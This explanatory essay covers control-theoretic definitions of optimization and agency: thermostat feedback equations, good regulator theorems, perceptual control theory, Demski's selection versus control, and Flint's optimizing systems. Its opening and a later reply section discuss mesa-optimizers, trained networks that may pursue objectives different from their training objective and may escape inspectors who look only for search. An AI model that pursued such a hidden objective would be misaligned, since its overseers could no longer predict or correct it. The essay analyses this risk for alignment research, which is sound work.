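# Selection, control and optimizing systems: control-theoretic definitions of optimization and agency

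## How a thermostat reaches a goal without a model

Optimization, in the loosest sense, means pushing some part of the world towards one outcome rather than others. Chess programs, natural selection and people looking for a flat all do this. Since about 2009, writers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and later on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, have tried to say which systems count as optimizers or agents. Several borrowed from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with autopilots, cruise controls and thermostats.

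The question matters for AI because a training algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters until the network scores well on some objective, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens if the trained network is itself an optimizer, perhaps with a different objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. They define an optimizer by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not qualify, so a bottle cap that keeps water in is not an optimizer. They are worried about systems that push coherently towards an unsafe outcome, and they admit in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary or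 sufficient for this.

A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows without any search. If such a simple device can do this, a trained network might also reach a goal without search, and an inspector who looked only for search would miss that the network had a goal.

### The feedback loop

A controller is a device that senses a variable and acts to keep it near a reference value despite disturbances. Richard Kennaway, who explained the subject to LessWrong readers in 2009, gave them the simplest case as an exercise. Let p be the sensed value (the "perception"), r the reference and o the controller's output. The controller follows one rule:

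o = c(r − p)

The environment responds to the output and to everything else that acts on the variable:

dp/dt = k·o + d

Here c is the gain, k measures how strongly the output moves the variable, and d is the disturbance. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d. If the disturbance is constant, p settles at r + d/(kc), leaving a permanent error of d/(kc). The distance from that resting point shrinks exponentially, falling to about 37 per cent of its previous value in each time constant, 1/(kc).

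With a reference of 20 degrees, kc = 20 per hour, and a room that loses 10 degrees an hour when the heater is off (d = −10), the room settles at 19.5 degrees with a time constant of 3 minutes. From 15 degrees, it reaches about 17.8 after 3 minutes and 19.3 after 9. If opening a window then doubles the loss, the room cools by half a degree with the loop running, whereas it would cool by a further 10 degrees in the first hour if the heater's output were fixed.

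Most wall thermostats are cruder than this. They switch the heater fully on below one temperature and fully off above another. A car's cruise control is closer to the formula. In the equations, a higher gain always reduces the leftover error, but real rooms and plumbing respond late, so a controller that reacts too strongly overshoots. People do the same with an unfamiliar shower when they turn the tap too far before the water temperature has had time to change.

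### The quarrel over models

Neither k nor d appears in the controller's rule. In "Without models" (2009), Kennaway concluded more generally that a controller can work with no model of what it controls, no knowledge of the disturbances and no predictions. By a model, Kennaway meant a structure inside the system whose parts relate to each other as the corresponding parts of the world do. The engineer who designs a thermostat has such a model, since they must know that heating warms the room and how powerful a heater it needs. The thermostat itself just compares the room's temperature with the reference and switches the heater on or off. When the air outside is hotter than the reference, it fails to keep the room at the reference but continues to follow the same rule. Kennaway accepted that engineers also build controllers that contain models, and claimed only that control does not require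 one.

Many readers answered that the model was there implicitly. One commenter proposed that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing one shortens the description of the other. You can infer the room temperature from a thermostat's sensor reading, so a thermostat has a model by this definition. Kennaway replied that people use the word this way only when discussing thermostats. Even if the bend in the device's metal strip counts as a one-variable model of the temperature, a thermometer contains the same model and controls nothing. The thermostat controls the temperature by following the rule "on below this, off above that", which doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

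Kennaway's argument seems stronger. Almost any two things in contact share some information, so a definition based on shared information applies even to a puddle and doesn't help anyone predict what is inside a thermostat. Another commenter pointed out, more persuasively, that for a well-studied class of problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the best linear controller produces exactly the same outputs as an ideal Bayesian reasoner. An observer can therefore work backwards from the controller's settings to the beliefs about disturbances that would justify them. But the observer has to assume what the costs are and how the reference behaves, and different assumptions yield different beliefs. The implicit model therefore exists, but the observer supplies part of it.

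Models can also help without being necessary. In a later argument with Kennaway, a commenter imagined a thermostat with a camera and a vast computer that could learn that cocktail glasses precede a party. If the guests will heat the room by 10 degrees and there is no air conditioning, letting the room run 2 degrees cold beforehand gives a total squared error of 2² + 8² = 68, compared with 0² + 10² = 100 for a thermostat that keeps the room at the target temperature until they arrive.

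### What the theorems assume

Kennaway's claim appears to contradict a well-known theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They considered a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that responds to each state with an action R, and an outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. They called a regulator optimal if it made the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that outcomes were as concentrated as they could be. If a regulator varies its action in the same state and this produces different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by more often choosing the action that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator can therefore randomize only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Removing this randomness doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves a fixed function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby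 call a model of the system.

This is a weak sense of "model", because the function may be constant, giving the same action in every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models*. The LessWrong post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the result concerns only how the regulator's outputs depend on its inputs, and implies nothing about its internal structure. Kennaway also objected that low entropy rewards a steady value whatever that value is, so a thermostat stuck at 40 degrees would score as well as one that holds 20.

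A thermostat fits the set-up badly because it senses the outcome only after the disturbance has acted, and has no access to the weather or the windows. Conant and Ashby call this arrangement error-controlled regulation and describe it as "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because some variation must always remain. They held that their theorem covers it in a weaker form. But the theorem is about regulators that achieve the minimum possible variation, and the thermostat in Kennaway's equations never does, since a higher gain would always narrow the spread further. Its output is still a fixed function of its reading. If that makes a model, the model is the formula c(r − p), and Kennaway can grant this without weakening the argument.

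In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defended the slogan by changing what counts as a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, as a careful reasoner's would. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees meets the definition, so an observer may credit it with beliefs about the room. A doorstop also meets the definition, but it has only one state and so only one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues call that model trivial. They suggest that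 a model becomes worth taking seriously as the agent's internal state and its environment become more intertwined, but they do not offer a measure of this.

Control theorists have a more demanding result, the internal model principle. Sontag (2003), in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, states roughly that a system that adapts to every disturbance in some class must contain a subsystem able to generate those disturbances. Francis and Wonham proved a version for linear systems in the 1970s. Their theorem requires the regulation to survive small changes in the system. Sontag explains that some such condition is unavoidable because a system whose output is always zero, whatever its input, needs no model. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, spell out the assumptions of a later, more abstract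 version. The environment must produce its disturbances without influence from the controller, and the whole system, wherever it starts, must eventually enter the target states and stay there. This version also has further technical conditions, one of which they find hard to motivate.

In the classic version the error has to vanish entirely, and here the thermostat fails by half a degree. The repair is instructive. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard prescription for cancelling a constant disturbance, which is an integrator, a component that accumulates past error:

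o = c(r − p) + a∫(r − p)dt

As long as any error remains, the integral keeps changing, so the room temperature can settle only at exactly 20 degrees. The first term is then zero, and the integral must equal −d/k, the output that offsets the heat loss. A number inside the controller now tracks d, the one outside quantity the controller does not sense. Kennaway counted such controllers among those without models, but elsewhere called a single number that follows another a trivial model. The flat denial in "Without models" looks too strong on this point, because this trivial model, unlike the thermometer's, helps explain the control.

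A theorem of a different kind concerns agents with many goals. Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, assume an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, which the agent observes in full and whose transition probabilities stay fixed. The agent receives a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and for every goal the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. Given such an agent, one can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone. The procedure poses either-or goals; whichever branch the agent pursues reveals which was likelier to succeed, and enough of these choices pin down the probability. For a transition of true probability P the estimate is off by at most

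√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and sequences of 101 sub-goals, the error bound is about 0.07. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a model with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

A thermostat does not come close to meeting these assumptions. Its dial accepts different references, but it cannot be set to reach 25 degrees and then 15, or to pursue whichever of two programmes is easier. A second theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent is optimal only for goals due at the very next step, its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. This is the case closest to a thermostat, and it supports Kennaway. If Richens and colleagues are right, the range and length of the tasks a system must handle determine whether it must have a model. *General Agents Contain World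 Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to less general agents. Richens and colleagues caution that even if a model can be recovered from an agent's policy, the agent may not use it for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous and notes that even a policy alone can be regarded as an implicit model.

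### Behaviour as the control of perception

In another of Kennaway's exercises, a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21. A candle placed beside it keeps it 5 degrees warmer than the room. Because a controller controls what it senses, the thermostat keeps its own temperature between 20 and 21, while the room falls to between 15 and 16.

William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, built a theory of mind on that fact in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). In perceptual control theory, people and animals vary their actions to hold their perceptions at reference values. Powers was arguing against the behaviourists, who looked for regular responses to stimuli. A person who wants the sun out of their eyes will move a shade left one time and right another, depending on where the sun is.

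The references come mostly from other loops. Vaniver's *Behavior* (2015), a summary of the book for LessWrong, describes a hierarchy that starts with muscle tension and rises through movements, postures and sequences such as walking to principles and "system concepts" at around the ninth level. A higher loop flexes the wrist by changing the references of the loops below it, not by computing a command for each muscle. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) uses driving as an example. A loop that controls the risk of an accident sets the reference for the distance to the car in front, and it sets a longer distance on ice. The highest loops have no loops above them, and genes or early experience supply their references.

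Two loops that control the same variable with different references conflict. In Kennaway's equations, with equal gains and no disturbance, the variable settles halfway between the references while the two controllers push against each other indefinitely. Powers worked out what happens when outputs have a maximum, as real ones do. If the references are far apart, both controllers reach their limit, their efforts cancel, and almost nothing resists a disturbance in the wide zone between the references. Powers saw the same pattern in someone who wants to be nice and also to be strong and self-sufficient. Such a person drifts with circumstances, finally objects to unfair treatment, and immediately softens the objection with an apology.

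The theory also supplies an experimental method called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter disturbs a variable and checks whether it moves as far as the disturbance alone would move it. If it hardly moves, and nothing is physically fixing it in place, a controller is probably at work. The open window was a test of this kind. The temperature was expected to fall 10 degrees over the hour, but it fell half a degree. The experimenter learns what the system is holding steady, and at what value, without examining its internals, whereas Hubinger and colleagues start from the internals.

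On LessWrong, a few enthusiasts championed Powers's theory, but most readers remained unconvinced. Alexander liked the lower levels, where the theory explains tremors as control loops that overcorrect, although the brain damage behind Parkinson's disease is not where the theory would place it. He was less convinced by the upper levels. If Lenin is controlling for communism, he should find another way to serve the cause when deprived of pen and paper. If he doesn't, a defender of the theory can always say that he was controlling for social status instead.

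Critics made the same complaint about perceptual control theory as a whole, arguing that enough loops can produce any behaviour, so knowing that a mind consists of loops does not help predict what it will do. Vaniver, writing in 2015, agreed with the premise and compared the theory to a high-level programming language, which does not much restrict what a program does either. On Vaniver's reading, the theory describes how the code divides into modules, which helps when one wants to find a fault or change something. That is a reasonable defence of a modelling language, but it gives up a good deal, because the theory risks being wrong only when someone names a particular variable and runs the test on it.

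### Maximizer, satisficer, controller

Vaniver also proposed the controller as a third kind of goal-seeker, beside two that LessWrong readers already knew. Let u be the effort a system spends and x = f(u) the result. With c again for the gain, the three are:

- Maximizer: choose u to make x as large as possible.
- Satisficer: choose the smallest u for which x ≥ x_min.
- Controller: set u = −c·e, where e = x − x_ref.

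The maximizer puts in any effort that raises x further. A satisficer, in the original sense, aims only to get x over a threshold. Vaniver's formula describes a "lazy" satisficer, which also uses as little effort as it can. The maximizer and the lazy satisficer both have to compare possible values of u, which requires some knowledge of f. The controller's formula does not contain f, and its effort shrinks as the error does.

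Vaniver recalled a conversation about an AI in charge of lighting the streets. Someone suggested that it might destroy the sun to stop the streets from getting too bright, and Vaniver replied that it might buy some umbrellas instead. A simple controller responds in proportion to the excess light, so a small excess produces a small effort.

This reassurance depends on the formula, however. If the controller includes the integrator that removed the thermostat's half-degree error, a small excess that the umbrellas fail to remove will keep driving the output higher until the excess ends or the hardware reaches its limit. Vaniver raised a separate concern, that the pessimistic assumptions about optimizers apply again once a system uses an optimizer anywhere, for instance to work out which action would best reduce an error. Vaniver thought control theory might help to preserve human values if it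 turned out to describe them well, but saw little use for it in the general problem of building an AI that keeps the values its makers intended, because results about utility functions seemed far easier to prove.

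## Selection and control in the guided missile and the chess program

Vaniver's maximizer compares possible levels of effort and picks one, while the controller only reacts to its error. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argued that a similar distinction applies to optimization in general, and that people make mistakes by ignoring it. The concept of optimization he wanted to split came partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had proposed a way to quantify it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

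### Optimization power

The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and some way of counting or weighting them. One takes the outcome that the system reached and asks what share of all the possible outcomes is at least as good. The smaller the share, the greater the optimization power, which Yudkowsky expresses in bits:

optimization power = log₂(1 / share)

A program that finds the best of 1,024 equally likely options scores 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If it finds only the 16th best, 16 of the 1,024 options are at least as good, and the score falls to 6 bits. Hitting a one-in-a-million target scores about 20 bits.

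The score measures how surprising so good an outcome would be if nothing were optimizing, so a high score is evidence that something was. But anyone can make a random string of coin tosses look optimized by supposing that some mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky therefore requires the supposed goal to improve an observer's predictions more than it complicates the description. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" predicts every toss without mentioning a goal. A driver taking a friend to the airport passes, because knowing the goal lets the friend predict where the trip will end, even if the friend doesn't know the city and can't predict any of the turns.

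The score doesn't depend on the number of trials or the time spent. A program that climbs the only hill in a landscape gets the same score as one that finds the highest of many peaks, if the two summits are equally rare. Yudkowsky accepted this in the comments, reasoning that a problem that one kind of search can't solve may be trivial for another.

The phrase "if nothing were optimizing" causes more trouble. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) makes it explicit by adding a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score is then log₂(1/p), where p is the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. A commenter objected that finding the right default is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but building that into the default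 distribution requires already knowing how hard each task is, which is close to what the score is meant to measure.

MacDermott also disliked relying only on a ranking, because the second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The alternatives that used the strength of preferences depended on arbitrary choices, such as the units of utility or whether the list of outcomes includes a terrible one that has no chance of happening.

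### Simulated annealing and the heat-seeking missile

Demski kept the formula but asked what the "space of possibilities" is. For some optimizers it is a list of options they can actually try, while for others it consists of things that could have happened but didn't.

Demski's prototype of a selection process is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. The program starts with a candidate solution, changes it slightly at random and scores the result. It keeps better candidates and sometimes keeps worse ones, which helps it get out of early dead ends. It keeps worse ones less often as the run goes on. The program can construct and score any option in the space, trying one option does not make another better or worse, and only the single candidate it outputs at the end matters. The most basic selection process is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, but it is weak because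 it runs only once.

A heat-seeking missile is the prototypical control process. It has sensors and fins, and it flies only one path. It can't turn left, finish the flight, and then go back and turn right to compare the results. Every adjustment affects both how close the missile gets to its target and which paths remain open to it. It gets partial feedback during the flight, but the full result is available only at the end, when it is too late to use.

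The measure is harder to apply to the missile because its score depends on which alternative flights an observer imagines. When a program picks the best of 1,024 options, somebody has to decide that the options are equally likely, but anyone can inspect the list and the scores. The missile's alternative flights never took place. If the imagined missile leaves the launcher in a random direction and 1 flight in 1,000 hits, the real hit scores about 10 bits. If it leaves well aimed but with its fins locked, perhaps 1 flight in 10 hits, and the same real flight scores 3.3 bits.

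The ranking of outcomes is also open to interpretation. A selection process uses an explicit objective, but a control process may not have one, in which case the observer has to infer it. A missile that chases a decoy flare does very well if the objective is to reach the hottest thing in the sky, but fails if the objective is to hit the aircraft. Demski says that one can measure a controller's power against either objective, but that neither is the correct one.

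### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski thought selection and control were both worth keeping as concepts, and objected that Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimizer paper had kept only selection. To show what a definition based only on selection leaves out, Demski ranked five objects by how much they resemble an agent.

A bottle cap does its job well but has no meaningful sensors or actuators, though one reader objected that a cap pushes back in proportion to the pressure on it until it breaks. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant is like a very complex thermostat, with so many sensors and responses that no single part represents the target, and it can achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings. A guided missile can also keep a simple model of where its target is and steer by a formula. Demski was not sure how real missiles work, but the classic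 rule, proportional navigation, fits this description. The missile turns at a rate proportional to how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating, so it is a controller with a reference of zero rotation. Such a missile may have a world model and represent an objective within it, yet still lack a goal in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because it doesn't search.

A chess program does search. In the game it is a controller, since it can't take back a move and each move changes what it can do next. Between moves, it generates many continuations, scores each one, and discards all but one without affecting its position on the board. Demski considered this arrangement, a control process with a selection process inside it, the best way known to build a powerful controller. Such a system is clearly agent-like and also satisfies the 2019 definition. Demski felt that systems become agent-like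 earlier on the ladder, and that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that ranks thermostats well above bottle caps and is defined without reference to search.

The chess program therefore has two scores: the quality of the options it finds, judged by its own evaluation of positions, measures it as a selection process, and its results against real opponents measure it as a control process. These scores can differ completely. A program that mistakenly values pawns above its queen could pick the best of a million continuations according to its own evaluation, which is 20 bits of selection, and still lose every game.

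Selection and control also nest in other ways. A selection process can produce a controller, as when engineers train a neural network to control a robot by running it many times in a physics simulation. Evolution produces living things in the same way, but tests them in the real world. A selection process can also contain a small control problem, because a good search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. Some algorithms choose their next trial using a model of how scores vary across the space, and a few even plan a series of trials. Planning a series is seldom worth the extra computation unless each trial takes a great deal of time or other resources.

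### Where to draw the line

Demski had no formal definition and tried out several. One candidate is the quality of the feedback, though it doesn't fit every case. If evaluating an option takes no resources, a program can check them all and output the best. The more resources evaluation takes, the more the program has to rely on choosing well, and when evaluation is impossible it gets one attempt, like the missile. But most neural networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which uses only a noisy estimate of how good each setting is, and a chess program can't compute the true value of a move. Demski still counts both as selection. He also counts a thermostat as a controller even if its thermometer is perfect.

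A reader with engineering experience objected that this account had the relationship backwards, because it treated control as a fallback for when search is impractical. The best way to heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. Control theory can prove this, so nobody needs to compare sequences of switching the heater on and off. The reader argued that people search when they can't do the mathematics or when it would take too long, and had just fixed an overshooting motor in two minutes by trying different settings because the proper analysis would have been tedious. Demski answered that search works best in games like chess, where the rules are completely known. Both are right about their own examples, but together the examples suggest that ignorance isn't what separates problems suited to search from those suited to control,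 since someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly still has no formula for the best move.

Whether a choice alters later choices may help distinguish control from selection, but it doesn't settle every case. Choices alter later ones in chess and missile flight, but not in simulated annealing. The multi-armed bandit is a counterexample. In this standard problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts, and pulling one lever changes nothing about the others. Demski still considers it a control problem, because the gambler actually wins or loses money on each pull and has to weigh learning about the machines against playing the one that seems best so far.

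The bandit example suggests a better criterion, the difference between offline and online optimization. In offline optimization only the end result counts, while in online optimization every step does. A network trained offline can perform terribly for a million steps if it performs well when training is over, but a half-trained network would be unsuitable for answering customers on a live website. Demski considered this the best definition so far and used it to explain a confusion about reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by reward. Researchers conceived these methods for agents that learn as they act, but often use them offline to produce a finished agent.

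Demski's counterexample to this criterion is natural selection, which seems "obviously" to be a selection process but runs online, with no trial period and no final output. Several readers concluded instead that natural selection is a poor example of selection, because its feedback is unreliable, each generation has to start from the last, and most possible genomes are out of its reach. Their argument is hard to fault, since the only evidence for Demski's view is the intuition that the definition was meant to explain.

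The last candidate is the difference between internal structure and outward effect. Calling something a selection process means that it works by generating and evaluating options, while calling it a control process describes how well it performs, whatever happens inside. But we can look at either kind of system in either way. When engineers test a trained network on new data, they judge the training algorithm by how well its one output, the network, performs in the world, much as they would judge a missile. When decision theorists describe a controller as if it had beliefs and preferences and chose the best action, they turn its task into a problem that a search could solve.

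Demski therefore suspected that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis, each more useful for some objects than for others. Analyzing the chess program requires both. There, the distinction matches the one between map and territory, because the program searches within its model of the game and the results come from the game itself. Demski ended the post "still somewhat confused", especially about how decision theory applies to things in the world.

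### Replies to Demski

A co-author of the mesa-optimizer paper liked the idea of two kinds of analysis and said the paper had concentrated on search because of how systems respond to very different inputs. A system that searches will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and conceded that behaviour is what ultimately causes harm, but said the group had failed to find a good definition based on behaviour alone. The co-author also doubted that the missile could do without search for long, since a missile that has to identify a worthwhile target and dodge countermeasures would probably need more than a formula.

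Adam Shimi, in *adamShimi's 2019 Reviews*, thought that Demski had come close to a more important distinction. Shimi separates internal optimization, which is search, from external optimization, which is pushing the world towards some outcome, as Alex Flint later defined it. He thinks that everything that optimizes internally also optimizes externally. Another reader disagreed, because a system that searches a faulty model may achieve nothing outside itself, like the chess program that overvalues its pawns. Shimi replied that the search still reliably pushes the computer's own memory towards a particular result. This reply defends his claim, but it means that external optimization need not affect anything beyond the machine.

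Another reviewer, who had studied control systems, doubted that the distinction helps with prediction. A robot built to search can imitate one built to follow rules, and vice versa, so knowing how a robot was designed rules out very little behaviour. The reviewer still found the distinction useful as a reminder of how many designs are possible. The reviewer is right about imitation in principle, but ignores the computing resources it can require. A table with a stored reply to every chess position would reproduce the moves of any search exactly, but no computer could hold it.

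### Goodhart's law in selection and control

David Manheim applied the distinction between selection and control to Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once something optimizes the proxy. Manheim used the example of a rocket, from design to flight. Early on, engineers may solve simple equations for the best design without comparing any options. Manheim called this direct solution and added it to Demski's two categories. The engineers then search through simulated designs, build and test a few real ones, and hand over to a guidance system, which is pure control.

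The selection and control stages are prone to different failures. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy differs from the goal, and picking the option with the highest proxy value also selects for that difference. A search for the most fuel-efficient route might choose one that swings round the sun and kills the crew. In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves the system into conditions where the model no longer holds. Manheim considered both especially dangerous for selection. In causal Goodhart, optimizing changes the situation. Test launches could, for instance, leave so much debris in orbit that later tests fail. Manheim thought this the more serious danger in control, because a controller can't try an outcome without bringing it about, and often can't undo it. For the same reason, an AI that only answers questions looks safer than one that acts, but it loses that safety if people rely on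 its answers to take irreversible actions.

Demski at first wanted to restrict Goodhart's law to selection, with a possible exception for causal Goodhart. A selection process has an explicit objective that one can compare with the true goal. Demski argued that observers read a goal into a controller, so there is no separate proxy to go wrong. Demski soon withdrew the restriction and said only that the law applies to controllers in a more complicated way. Manheim agreed that the matter was still fuzzy.

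Kennaway's example of a thermostat with a candle beside it suggests that Demski was right to withdraw the claim. The thermostat's proxy is the reading at its own sensor, which Powers's test can identify without guessing at intentions. The thermostat kept that reading on target while the room stayed too cold. If someone mounts it beside the radiator instead, its own heating breaks the link between the reading and the room's temperature.

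### Maps, territory and prediction

Two later posts define Demski's distinction differently. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth (2021) made the suggestion about maps the definition. Someone might want to find, in a heap of rocks, the heaviest one that does not outweigh a reference weight. They can take each rock in turn, compare it with the reference on a balance, and, if it is not too heavy, compare it with the best rock so far. Or they can weigh every rock beforehand, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on the numbers. The first search runs on the world and the second on a model of it.

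Making the map takes effort and adds sources of error, such as a scale that drifts or a label on the wrong rock, but it can be done before the task is known. With 1,024 rocks, the balance method takes up to 2,048 weighings for every new reference weight. Once the masses are in a sorted list, about 10 comparisons are enough, and the same list can be used to find the lightest rock or a set with a given total. Wentworth concluded that maps are worth making when a system doesn't know in advance which goal it will have to serve. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, in which an agent must have a model because of the range of its goals. If someone reversed its evaluation of positions, a chess program could play to lose without any new knowledge of the rules.

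Wentworth's version also clears up two of Demski's difficulties. Wentworth argues that counterfactuals always exist in a model. The missile's baseline was hard to find because the imagined flights exist only in the observer's map, and nothing about the missile determines which map to use. Natural selection, which was a problem for the offline criterion, counts as search in the territory. It tries out DNA sequences in living organisms and reaches only a tiny part of the space of all possible sequences, even though people may describe it as searching the whole space.

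Some readers doubted that the new distinction was any sharper, since a spreadsheet is also a physical object and both methods therefore store information in the world. One reader described a missile that flies to the right area by satellite positioning and then homes in with its sensors, which combines the two methods. A more serious problem is that Wentworth lists water flowing downhill beside the thermostat and the missile. Water has no sensor and corrects nothing, so search in the territory includes much that Demski would not call control.

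*Optimisation* (2026) uses "selective" in almost the opposite sense to Demski's "selection". It calls behaviour predictive if it is guided by predictions of what will bring about an outcome, and selective if it exists because a process selected it for bringing that outcome about. A hacker who works out how to enter a secure system is predictive, while bacteria that become resistant to an antibiotic are the product of selection. A program that plays Connect Four by searching ahead counts as predictive, although Demski would place the search under selection. A footnote extends "predictive" to things made by a designer who used predictions, so the thermostat and the missile seem to qualify because of their engineers.

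Where a system's competence came from affects what one should expect of it. According to *Optimisation*, a predictive system can pursue its goal in new circumstances to the extent that its model is sound. A selected behaviour tends to generalize poorly and need not involve any intention to reach the outcome it was selected for. People who mistake such behaviour for planning will therefore expect too much of it outside the conditions that shaped it. *Optimisation* acknowledges that the two categories overlap, since selection can produce systems that predict, including human beings.

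Commenters on the post disagreed about gradient descent, which the post counts as selective. One objected that the method has no population of candidates, so nothing competes or gets rejected. Another replied that all the possible small steps from the current network compete, and the one with the steepest predicted improvement wins. The dispute hardly matters under Demski's offline criterion, because whoever trains a network this way cares only about the final network.

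## Optimizing systems, from a square-root program to a tree

To score the missile, Demski had to imagine the same flight without its guidance, and so had to decide which part does the optimizing. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) avoided that decision by considering the optimizer and its surroundings together. Flint calls a physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

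The configuration space contains every possible arrangement of the system's parts. The larger set is the basin of attraction, and a perturbation is any change to the arrangement while the process is running. Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. They end up with the same house from almost any starting arrangement of the materials, and if someone knocks down a wall overnight, they rebuild it. If someone scrambles the chamber so badly that no builder survives, no house gets built. The system has left its basin, and Flint says it has died. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power depends on how improbable the finished house is, whereas Flint looks mainly at whether the house still gets built after a disturbance.

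### The square root of two

Flint starts with a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. Its objective is (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. The program begins with an estimate of 1, computes the slope of the objective there, and takes a small step downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

The program repeats this step until the slope is almost zero. Near the root, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error, so the estimate converges exponentially, as the room temperature does in Kennaway's equations.

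Most programs crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrites a variable in the middle of a calculation, but this one recovers. If someone changes the estimate to 10 while the loop is running, the next value is 6.08, and the estimate continues down to 1.414. Working through the formula shows that two of Flint's claims are not quite true: that the program would recover from any number the computer can represent, and that it has a single target.

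| Estimate overwritten with | Next value | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.08 | 1.414 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −1.414 |
| 22 | −20.42 | 1.414 |
| 30 | −77.76 | diverges |
| 0 | 0 | stops at 0 |

Starting from 20, the slope is so steep that the first step carries the estimate past zero, and it settles on the negative root. Starting from 22, the estimate crosses zero twice and settles on the positive root. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last. From 30, the estimate goes to −77.76, then to about 1,802, then to about −23 million. At exactly 0, the objective has a peak where the slope is zero, so the program stops there.

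The basin is therefore finite, and its size depends on the step size. A step size of 0.0001 would extend the limit to about 70.7, but the program would then need roughly ten times as many steps near the root. The basin also depends on the target set. If the target set contains only the positive root, the basin has gaps, including one around 20. Adding the negative root closes that gap, but the program can then reach the target set and return -1.414 to someone who wanted 1.414, because both roots minimize the objective equally well.

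### A ball, a robot and a tree

A ball rolling in a valley is also an optimizing system, since it comes to rest at the bottom no matter where on the slopes it starts. Flint compares such systems by their robustness, duality and retargetability.

Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large each can be. The ball recovers from changes to its position and speed, but turning it into a cube or putting a barrier across the slope will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Flint concludes that optimization is a matter of degree, with a range of systems between the ball alone and the ball with a robot. The robot also adds weaknesses, since a single flipped bit in its memory may disable it, while hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling.

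Duality is how clearly one can separate the part that does the optimizing, which Flint calls the engine, from the part it acts on. The robot is easy to separate from the ball. Flint expected systems like this to withstand changes to the object but to break when someone tampers with the engine. A commenter replied that a well-built AI might survive the loss of a server, or even small bugs in its own code, and still clearly be the engine. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

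Retargetability is the extent to which a tiny physical change gives the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. If someone reverses one sign in the robot's code, the robot will work just as persistently to put the ball at the highest point. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball comes to rest. Flint suggested that retargetability might be close to what people mean by an agent.

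The tree is Flint's main example of a system without a separate engine. It grows in a sealed plot 100 metres on each side, and its targets are all the arrangements in which it has grown as large as its biology and the plot allow. It can start as a seed or a half-grown tree. If a branch is cut off, the tree still reaches one of its targets, though a different one. Even a tree felled at the base can sprout a new trunk.

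Natural selection explains why such a tree exists, but it isn't something inside the plot that makes this one grow. DNA comes closer to being the engine, because it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be fatal. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that feed them. Changing the shape of the tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells at once, so Flint places the tree's retargetability between the ball's and the robot's. The tree would have been easier to retarget when it was a single fertilized cell, because one edit would have been enough.

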